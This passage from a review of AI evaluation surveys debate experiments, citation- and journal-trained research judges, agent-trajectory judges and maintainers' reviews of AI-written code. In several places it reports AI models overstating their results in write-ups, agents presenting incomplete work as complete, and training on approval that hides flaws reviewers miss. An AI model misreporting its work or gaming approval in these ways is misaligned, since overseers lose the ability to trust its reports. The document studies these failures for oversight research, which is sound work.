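2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.
3. The participant reads the debate and picks again.

Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. It started below 50% because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants held a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison group, a single copy of the model argued for one statement, which was the true one in half of the cases. Accuracy in that group did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate corrected some false beliefs, but judges who are right 57.6% of the time are still a poor source of labels.

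Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers counted votes within groups, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate. Discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. This is another reason to collect verdicts separately.

Two other experiments with human judges make debate look less useful. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw the model argue for both verdicts on a sentence did no better than raters without help. They could also search the web, which may be why the arguments didn't help. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned an AI about four problems each. Reading arguments for both answers first didn't improve their overall accuracy, though it did help when the AI's own answer was wrong.

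Replacing the human judge with a weaker model is cheaper but unreliable. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites a 2025 study of four oversight methods. Debate did best in that study, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

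### Approval and correctness

Researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments because the questions had known answers. Without those answers, the participants who grew more confident in a wrong answer would have looked like well-informed judges. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues argue that known answers are normally missing in hard-to-supervise work, where people's approval of an output doesn't show that it is correct. Their main example is an overall safety assessment, which uses many studies to estimate whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims.

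Training on approval makes the problem worse because it discourages the flaws reviewers notice and leaves the rest alone. Suppose reviewers would reject 80 of a model's 100 flawed papers and approve the other 20. If training cuts the 80 to 5 and leaves the 20 unchanged, the model produces far fewer flawed papers, but reviewers now catch only a fifth of them instead of four-fifths. The approval rate would rise whether the unnoticed flaws were trivial or fatal.

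AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. Agents can produce research faster than people can read it, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

Choosing better judges and designing better tools for them would help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They also see a problem with splitting the task, since the parts may still need judgement, such as deciding how much can be learned about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller, deliberately misaligned one. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether this holds for AI safety research.

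The other difficulty is combining the results from the parts. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory has a one-in-ten chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is about one in ten. Even if every study is sound given its assumptions, we can still be far too confident in the combined conclusion. Debate usually treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, so it offers no way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another.

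This effect can be large in panels of LLM judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, errors within panels made up of a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Predictions of panel accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points on the two benchmarks tested. Accounting for the measured correlation reduced the gap to less than one point. But measuring the correlation required known answers, which nobody has for ten studies of whether a future system is safe.

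### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about much of the same research. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it:

- *Number-go-up* work aims to improve a clear measure, such as how well a model predicts text.
- *Normal science* relies on experiments and mathematics. Evaluators ask whether an explanation fits the data and what new results it predicts.
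- *Conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, offers no such checks in time, so people can only think and argue about it.

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science because experiments expose mistaken ideas and experts tend to come to agree. He counts much safety research as normal science, such as experiments on whether a model cheats in training or hides its reasoning. Researchers can repeat these experiments quickly and inspect the model's internals, which gives them better access to their subject than most biologists have. He expects AI systems to take over this work first and then help develop ways of judging the conceptual part of safety research.

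The two views overlap considerably. Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, and he doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could evaluate new string theory by dividing up the task or listening to debates. His aim is more modest, since he asks how to get research at the level of the best human experts, while Bowkis and colleagues are also concerned with arguments that no human can follow.

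Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how much hidden judgement the experimental work contains. Carlsmith sees interpreting an experiment as an ordinary scientific problem, because a wrong interpretation usually makes predictions that someone can test. Bowkis and colleagues worry that errors in small choices, like those in automated red teaming, carry over into the safety assessment. In science, later work usually corrects such errors, but the correction may come too late if a developer has already released a dangerous system.

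For a developer collecting first labels, the disagreement matters most for claims that no affordable experiment can settle. Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies in full to those claims, and more agreement among the experts would not answer it. When an experiment can test a claim, its result can correct the experts' verdicts.

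## Judging novel research by citations, publication and results

An experiment can correct experts' verdicts on a research idea, but testing every idea would cost far more than asking experts. For existing research, citations and acceptance by selective journals provide cheaper evidence. Both are *proxy signals*, measurable things that a developer can use in place of a human judgement of quality. Two studies from 2026 trained judges on these signals and tested the judges in fields that had supplied none of the training labels.

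### Citations as labels

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built preference pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow subject and about the same time, and the one with more citations counted as better. The team kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so a paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12 but not 15. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

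The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. In training, it received a reward of 1 for picking the right paper and 0 for picking the wrong one. Tong and colleagues trained eight open models this way and tested them on 1,000 pairs of other papers with wider citation gaps. The papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half the higher count.

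They measured consistent accuracy, which requires the right answer in both orders, so guessing gives 25%. Qwen3-30B rose from 69.7% to 82.7% with training. GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 81.6% without that training, though it may have learned during pretraining which of these papers became well known. Qwen3-30B gained about as much on papers that appeared after its release, so memory can't explain its improvement from training.

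The gains also persisted, at 8 to 12 points, when both papers were linked to the same computer scientist or covered closely matched topics, so the judge had evidently learned more than which authors or topics attract citations.

### Journal tiers as labels

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They instead used the journal's decision to publish. In eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". In all fields except management, the researchers checked the tiers against citation metrics and established journal rankings, so the tiers aren't fully independent of citations.

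Gong and colleagues reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its question and theory but no methods, results or names. They then trained models to predict the tier of the journal that had published it. Each field supplied between 2,094 and 5,593 training examples, and all the test articles appeared after June 2025. In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated the same 120 test pitches:

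| Evaluator | Correct tier, management |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 general models, average | 31.1% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Best general model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four trained judges | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority vote leaves out 31 pitches on which the experts tied. In the other fields, the best trained judge scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

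The table makes experts and general models look worse at judging research than they probably are. Judges can only pick the exact tier if they know where the boundaries lie on this list, and the trained judges had seen thousands of examples showing them. The experts agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on the tier (a kappa of 0.047). Six of the 11 general models never used the lowest tier.

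Most of the gap disappeared when Gong and colleagues showed models two management pitches at a time and asked for the better one. The trained GPT-4.1 judge was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the same model without training and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. The experts did not take this test. Training on journal tiers added about eight points on pairs, whereas it had raised the smaller models by more than 30 points on tiers.

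Some of what the judges learned may be about journals more than ideas. In psychology, three of the eight journals in the top two tiers mainly publish reviews, while the lowest tier includes specialist journals on religion and on people's relationship with nature. A judge could score well by learning that pitches about religion belong at the bottom. Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would also succeed if such surface cues were enough. But an untrained model hasn't learned which subjects go with which tier on this list, so its failure doesn't rule out this explanation.

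### How much carried over to other fields

To test transfer, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on only their 75,530 computer science pairs. Gong and colleagues tested their management judges on the other seven social sciences. Both studies used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, which allows a rough comparison based on how much of the benefit of training survives in a new field:

share of gain kept = (E − U) / (F − U)

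U is the untrained model's accuracy in the test field, E is its accuracy after training only on other fields, and F is its accuracy after training on data that includes the test field. The figures for the social sciences are averages over the seven fields.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | U | E | F | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Computer science | Physics | 51.8% | 60.6% | 74.1% | 39% |
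| Qwen3-30B | Computer science | Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Computer science | Physics | 56.2% | 76.5% | 77.1% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | Management | Seven social sciences | 25.0% | 32.4% | 58.1% | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B | Management | Seven social sciences | 27.6% | 33.3% | 65.0% | 15% |

Training on computer science improved Qwen3-30B by 6.5 points in physics, compared with 16.8 from training on all fields. The same computer science training improved the older Qwen2.5-14B by 20.3 points in physics, out of a possible 20.9. A developer who had tried only one of these models would have misjudged how much the other gained in physics from computer science training.

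Tong and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the scoring rule may account for some of it, because consistent accuracy penalises judges swayed by the order of the papers. Before training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 5.3%, far below guessing, so the order of the papers must have decided most of its verdicts. Learning to ignore the order raises the score in every field, even if the judge learns nothing about research. Qwen2.5-14B had more room for this improvement than Qwen3-30B, but it also ended up more accurate in physics (76.5% against 70.9%), which better consistency alone is unlikely to explain.

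The computer science judges also had only a tenth as much training data as those trained on the full set. This seems to matter little in computer science, where Qwen3-30B scored 82.7% with the smaller set and 83.5% with the full one. But the full set contained almost 600,000 physics pairs. Training a judge on a mixed set of 75,530 pairs would have separated the effect of the amount of data from that of its subject, but Tong and colleagues did not do this.

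Gains were smaller on biology preprints, a source none of the judges had trained on. On 160 pairs of these preprints, training on all fields raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of nine pairs, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.1% to 56.3%.

Transfer was weaker still in the social sciences. The GPT-4.1 judge fell from 55.0% in management to an average of 37.9% in the other fields, and the Qwen3-4B judge fell from 59.2% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3% across all eight fields with no training. In a new field, a small judge trained on a neighbouring one therefore did about as well as a strong general model that was only prompted.

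Similarity between subjects also didn't predict which fields the judge would do well in. Public administration seems close to management, yet the Qwen3-30B judge scored 25.0% there and 41.0% in political science. Each score comes from 200 pitches and has a margin of error of about seven points, so only large differences like this one are informative.

### Pairs and tiers

Guessing gives 25% in both studies, but the tasks are very different. Both papers in a pair come from the same field, so the judge only has to rank them. To name a paper's tier, the judge must also know how high the field's standards are.

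The management judges' ability to tell which ideas are better may have carried over to other fields more successfully than their scores suggest. In all seven fields, they put too many pitches in the "strong" tier and too few in the "limited" one. A judge that put every economics pitch one tier too high, but left the top tier where it was, would be right only about the top quarter of the pitches. It would score 25%, the same as guessing, even though it had the pitches in almost perfect order. Gong and colleagues tested pairs only in management, so this explanation is untested elsewhere.

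The two studies also used different amounts of training data, 4,479 management examples and 75,530 computer science pairs, so they can't show whether citations transfer better than journal tiers. In a field without labels, a developer who compares outputs in pairs at least avoids guessing where the boundaries between tiers lie.

### What the two signals miss

Citations and journal decisions record what other researchers approved of. If a whole field shares a mistake, as nineteenth-century physicists did about the aether, its researchers will favor papers that repeat the mistake when they choose what to cite. A judge trained on those citations would learn to favor such papers too.

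Unusual work is at particular risk of being undervalued. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers receive few citations at first and become influential much later. Until then, such a paper can appear in the training data only ranked below a more cited paper or above an even less cited one. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that journals favour incremental work over novel work, and warn that judges may inherit this bias. Neither study measured how its judges treat ideas that were unpopular at first and later proved right, which would be the most direct test.

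Publication standards also change. When Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on management articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on the 2025 articles, while the judge trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, apparently because competition to publish in those journals had grown.

Agreement between proxies is only weakly reassuring. Tong and colleagues' Qwen3-30B judge, trained on citations, also picked the paper with the better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a major machine-learning conference. But each pair consisted of one paper from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, and reviewers' scores, like citations, reflect approval by the same community.

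A new field has no such records, and even established fields lack some of them. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, studied quantum research, which has citations but few structured public reviews. They asked seven researchers to compare 25 pairs of proposals each, then used 15 of each researcher's pairs to adapt a judge to that person and the other 10 to test it. Two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs. A single label for the whole community would have counted one of them as wrong, although they may have valued different things, such as novelty or broad usefulness.

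Fan and colleagues also tried starting this adaptation from several existing judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect, starting from Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge gave 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Auto-J, a general-purpose judge, and 0.69 for Fan and colleagues' own starting point. Citation training may therefore help somewhat to predict what individual researchers prefer, but with 70 test comparisons, each difference amounts to only a few pairs.

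### Ideas that nobody carried out

Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a second model to propose a follow-up to a paper from its title and abstract. The model wrote several proposals for each paper, the judge compared them, and each proposal's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three general models then compared the trained model's proposals with those it had written before training, and the majority chose the trained model's proposal 81.5% of the time.

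Citation training added only 8.5 points to the win rate, which was already 73.0% when the researchers used an untrained judge for the reward. The three evaluators also answered the same question as the judge, namely which paper would receive more citations, so they may share its mistakes.

Tong and colleagues defend these evaluators by noting that their majority vote is right for 84.4% of real citation pairs. But both abstracts in each of those pairs describe finished research. A proposal's abstract can describe a large improvement that no experiment has produced, and an evaluator that reads only the abstract cannot tell that the improvement is untested. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

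*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), an earlier study, did carry ideas out. It started with ideas that experts had already scored, all about prompting language models. Human researchers had written some, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the others. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea on a topic they knew, without saying where it came from. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then reviewed the papers.

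| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas, this difference is not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly further than the human ideas' scores. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

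The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Once there were results, almost every review discussed them. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier work, heavy computing requirements and unsuitable measurements, which they had rarely mentioned when judging only the idea.

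Some AI ideas also required more work than anyone could do in the time available. Six called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out these six did not change the result.

Scores before and after were only weakly related, and for AI ideas the excitement scores had a moderately negative relation. A judge trained to match experts' opinions of proposals could match them well and still predict poorly which proposals will work.

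Carrying out a research idea costs far more than asking experts for their opinion of it. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the work and reviews came to about $2,900 per idea, before computing costs. Experts still gave the final scores, so the method depends on human judgement, though with more evidence to judge from. A good idea can also score badly if the person assigned to it does poor work.

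### Reviews of finished research

Once an AI system has written a complete paper, its developer can submit it to a conference and use the decision as a label. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why such labels are noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

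These two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and only 12 of those are the same, they disagree about 24 papers, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues used more careful judges. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, and had that paper's authors grade the answer. The authors had worked on the question for months, and the agent could not find their results online. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments.

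The authors gave the two resulting papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, but they drew broad conclusions from small tests. One tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signals existed. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two questions are a very small sample. Still, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, so other experts can check the faults they describe.

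The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Another reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It was right not to, since both papers were bad, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Measuring its accuracy would also require testing it on papers that deserve acceptance.

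The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later raised, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints as about equally important, and mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A judge of research must notice flaws and also recognise which ones make the conclusion worthless.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had misrepresented their experiments. However, models did overstate their results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but a judge that had read only their write-ups could have scored both far too high. Rerunning a method and measuring its gain avoids this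 problem if the research has a measurable result.

### Correct proofs and important theorems

Mathematics has a stronger check than any of these. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how persuasive the accompanying text is.

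On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to the Xena Project's November post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. For the rest, mathematicians have to read the arguments themselves or translate them into a formal language so that a computer can check them.

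The checker verifies the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that it expresses the original problem. That is usually much easier than checking a long proof. After both steps, correctness can be judged without preference data, and the result can even refute what experts believed.

None of this shows whether a theorem matters. Lean accepts a proof that 7,919 is a prime number as well as a proof of a famous conjecture. In OpenAI's case, people had already partly judged importance by choosing the list of about 4,000 problems given to the model. A system that picks its own theorems would have no such guidance and could produce an unlimited number of correct but pointless results.

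Ranking correct theorems by importance still depends on the proxies, with all their weaknesses. Citations to the new manuscripts will take years to accumulate. Tong and colleagues' judge could rank the abstracts today, and mathematics was its best field, at 89.7%. But it learned from papers that mathematicians had chosen to write, and the two papers in each test pair differed widely in citations. It might do worse on hundreds of machine-written papers, where a polished abstract is no longer a sign that someone thought the problem worth months of work.

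Reviews by language models may not fill this gap either. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that such reviews give too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviews. In formal mathematics, a proof checker already settles most questions of validity, but not novelty. A developer with limited expert time would do better to run the checker first and ask mathematicians only which of the theorems that pass are worth knowing.

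## Judging long agent runs and unfamiliar code

Few kinds of work can be checked as strictly as a formal proof. When an agent plans a trip, edits a spreadsheet or repairs a program, it leaves a result and a trajectory (the steps it took), and a judge has to assess one or both. For programs, developers can also run automated tests, but these settle only some questions.

### Final states, steps and whole trajectories

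An *outcome judge* decides from the final state, such as the finished file, whether the agent completed the task. This takes little work, and the result is usually what the user cares about. But if an agent frees up disk space by deleting the user's photographs, the final state may look like a success. And if a run of 50 actions fails, the verdict doesn't show which action caused the failure.

A *step judge* rates each action. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team at the Chinese company Tencent, tests judges of agents that operate a computer through its screen. It defines a correct action as one that makes success more likely:

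P(success, given the state after the action) > P(success, given the state before it)

Closing a document without saving was a mistake if it lowered the agent's chance of success from 60% to 30%. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, so annotators judged whether each action had helped. A run can succeed despite bad actions or fail despite good ones, so judgments of individual actions don't establish whether the run succeeded.

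Errors also accumulate when a judge evaluates a run step by step. If it judges each action correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges every action in a 40-action run correctly is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

A *trajectory judge* reads the whole record and gives a single verdict. It can penalise the deletion of the photographs and credit a sensible recovery from an error, but it has much more to read.

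### How length hides failures

Suppose an agent has to add up a company's travel costs. At step 4 it mistakenly reads a column that includes cancelled trips. It then correctly converts the currencies, adds up the figures and draws a chart. An outcome judge that sees only the chart has no reason to doubt it, and a step judge may approve every action but one. A trajectory judge has all the evidence, but it must connect a column heading at step 4 with the wording of the request and the final total, across pages of tool output.

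The agent's closing report is much shorter than the full record of the run, but it may omit what went wrong. If the file for one month was missing, for example, the agent might add up the other months and present the total as complete. A judge that reads only the report would assess the run as if the file had been there.

### Comparing whole trajectories

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an agent uses software tools. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools. The pairs test planning, recovery from errors, requests that no available tool can help with, and unsafe requests that the agent should refuse. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by various models. The researchers added faults to the rest, such as a budget error or a failed tool call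 that the agent repeats unchanged.

Language models supplied the labels. A panel of them scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and a further model comparison had to confirm which trajectory in each pair was better. Two people also compared 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. This shows that the criteria are clear, but it doesn't measure how often people agree with the models' labels.

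The best judge, the general-purpose model Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%, where guessing would score 50%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters averaged 69.21%. No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 led on refusals with 84.8% but scored 45.8% on the hardest planning tasks, which can't be distinguished from guessing because there were only 73 pairs.

Wang and colleagues also grouped the results by the number of turns in a run:

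| Turns | LLM judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Judging accuracy peaks on runs of 16 to 20 turns, so length isn't the only thing that makes a run hard to judge. Many of the shortest runs test whether the agent should use a tool at all, which judges find difficult. On the longest runs, reward models do hardly better than guessing.

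When length is measured in tokens, LLM judges' accuracy dropped most steeply, and several judges fell below chance on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLM judges dropped more because they read both trajectories in one prompt, which doubles the length. But the longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens and the average is below 7,000 in every category, so very few pairs can exceed 32,000 tokens.

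The judges also made mistakes that have little to do with length. They favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the run that completed the original plan. They counted an unchanged retry of a failed call as an attempt at recovery. Some of these mistakes could come from favouring thoroughness, which usually works well in chat.

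An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing among runs. On a separate tool-use benchmark, the researchers had an agent attempt each task four times and let a judge pick one attempt. Random picks scored 49.3%, and always picking the best attempt would have scored 61.5%. Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1%, about half of the possible gain. Llama-3.2-8B, which had scored 50.7% on Plan-RewardBench, did hardly better than random.

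### Judging computer use from screenshots

In *CUARewardBench*, human annotators decided whether each of 272 runs had succeeded without harmful side effects, and whether each of 346 individual actions had helped. The runs cover ten categories of software, including a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The judges had to rely on screenshots.

The best single judge, the vision-language model GLM-4.5V, classified 80.1% or 82.0% of the runs correctly, depending on its prompt. The prompt mainly changed how strict the judge was. With the more lenient prompt, it accepted 93% of the successful runs and 29% of the failed ones. With the stricter prompt, it accepted 77% of the successful runs and 17% of the failed ones.

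When judging individual actions, no single judge was right more than 67.9% of the time. The team had deliberately selected difficult actions, including good ones that weren't obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable, so this result doesn't show that judging steps is always harder than judging outcomes.

One of the judges shows how far narrow training carries over. Its developers had fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 860 runs of 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, with labels from GPT-4o. The table compares it with the same model before this training, using counts that follow from the published rates:

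| Judge | Chrome runs judged correctly | Other runs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21 of 30 | 141 of 242 (58%) |
| After training on Chrome | 21 of 30 | 128 of 242 (53%) |

The Youtu-Agent Team attributes the poor result to the narrow training data. That may explain the loss on other software, but the judge did no better on Chrome either, so the labels or the training method may also have contributed. Training mostly made the judge stricter, and it accepted only a fifth of successful runs, down from half.

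The team also examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors. In about a third, the judge had the right information but reasoned badly. In another 30%, it misread the screen, for instance by missing that an agent hadn't struck through the last few characters of a line. About 15% came from gaps in its knowledge of the software. For example, one agent had to enlarge the text but magnified the whole screen, and the judge did not distinguish between the two settings.

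In one case, the task was to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size. A better model could not have judged the result from those screenshots either, but a one-line script could have read the size.

To make the verdicts more reliable, the team combined three judges, built from two models and two prompts, and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. The published rates imply that this panel gave a verdict on 178 of the 272 runs and was correct on 163 of those (92%). For individual actions, it gave a verdict on 45% and was correct on 83% of those.

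In a new domain, a developer could send human experts the runs on which the judges disagree. But the team selected this combination using the same runs it reports results on, and did not try it in training. If the panel abstains mostly on unusual runs, an agent trained on the rest would learn little from the unusual ones. The panel was also unanimously wrong about 15 runs, so a developer would never have sent those to an expert.

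### Judges that look for evidence

A judge can also gather evidence that the output doesn't contain. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that searches Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it compares two long answers. To make training pairs without human labels, they had a language model write a question based on a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

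During training, the judge received credit for suitable searches only if its final verdict was correct. When the researchers gave no credit for searching, the judge mostly stopped searching and guessed. When they gave credit regardless of the verdict, it searched far too much.

On new pairs from its three training domains, the judge was right 91.3% of the time, while a judge trained on the same training pairs but unable to search reached 68.0%. On two collections outside those domains, the searching judge's accuracy fell to 79.4% and 77.7%, an average of 78.5%. Its large advantage almost disappeared there, since RRM-7B, a judge of the same size that cannot search, averaged 78.1%.

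Both results have caveats. RRM-7B was trained on 420,000 examples and the searching judge on 27,000. Answers in RewardBench, one of the two outside collections, are also much shorter, so there is less to look up. In the training domains, the labels are questionable. DeepSeek-V3.1, a strong general model, agreed with only 33% of the medical labels, far below chance. It may have favored fluent but unsupported claims, or some of the answers written without the document may have been better.

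Hu and colleagues tested written answers, not agent runs. For a run, a judge could do the equivalent of a search by opening the files the agent changed, querying the database it updated or running the program it wrote. This would have settled the size of the compressed image, and would also reveal a missing file that the agent didn't report.

### What tests establish

For code, the most common evidence of this kind is a set of tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result. Tests need no preference pairs, and they can catch errors that are easy to miss when reading the code.

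Passing its tests shows that a program behaves as expected on the inputs tested. *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a task in which an agent wrote a JavaScript function that applies an operation to every element of a list. The six tests don't check what the function returns or how it handles gaps in the list. The agent's version returned the list and skipped the gaps, while the maintainer's version did neither. Neither the instructions nor the tests specify which behaviour is right.

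Most tests also don't check whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code, or whether it duplicates code elsewhere in the codebase. They reveal a security flaw only if someone thought to test for it.

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, point out that tests also require code that can run on its own, and that most real code depends on other software. Language models can write the tests, but these are often brittle or wrong. Measurements of running time are unreliable unless the conditions are tightly controlled.

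Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write the tests in open-source projects to check one particular change. A different solution to the same problem may fail those tests even if it works.

### Maintainers' reviews of code that passed

The people who maintain a codebase decide whether to accept (merge) a proposed change (a pull request). Their decision covers much of what tests leave out.

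In its 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed all of the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four passing changes all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing each of these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had needed for a whole task.

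METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) corrects two weaknesses of the earlier study, which had a tiny sample and used reviewers who were not the projects' maintainers. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades agents with tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

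The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions vary considerably. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their scores were about 24 points lower than the test scores on average, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

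Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Valid changes rarely failed the tests. In a small check covering 27 issues, this happened for only one.

Test scores can also overstate progress. The share of changes that maintainers would accept hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more changes passed the tests and failed only on quality. A developer who looked only at the tests would have seen a large improvement.

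METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer usually revises a change after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. However, the maintainers had been asked to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

These models are no longer current, but newer ones have had similar trouble with harder tasks. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down their standards as criteria. *Blockers* are faults that would stop them from merging a change, such as a wrong result, poor performance or edits beyond the scope of the task. Lesser faults, such as awkward style, count separately, so good style can't make up for a blocker the way it could in a weighted rubric.

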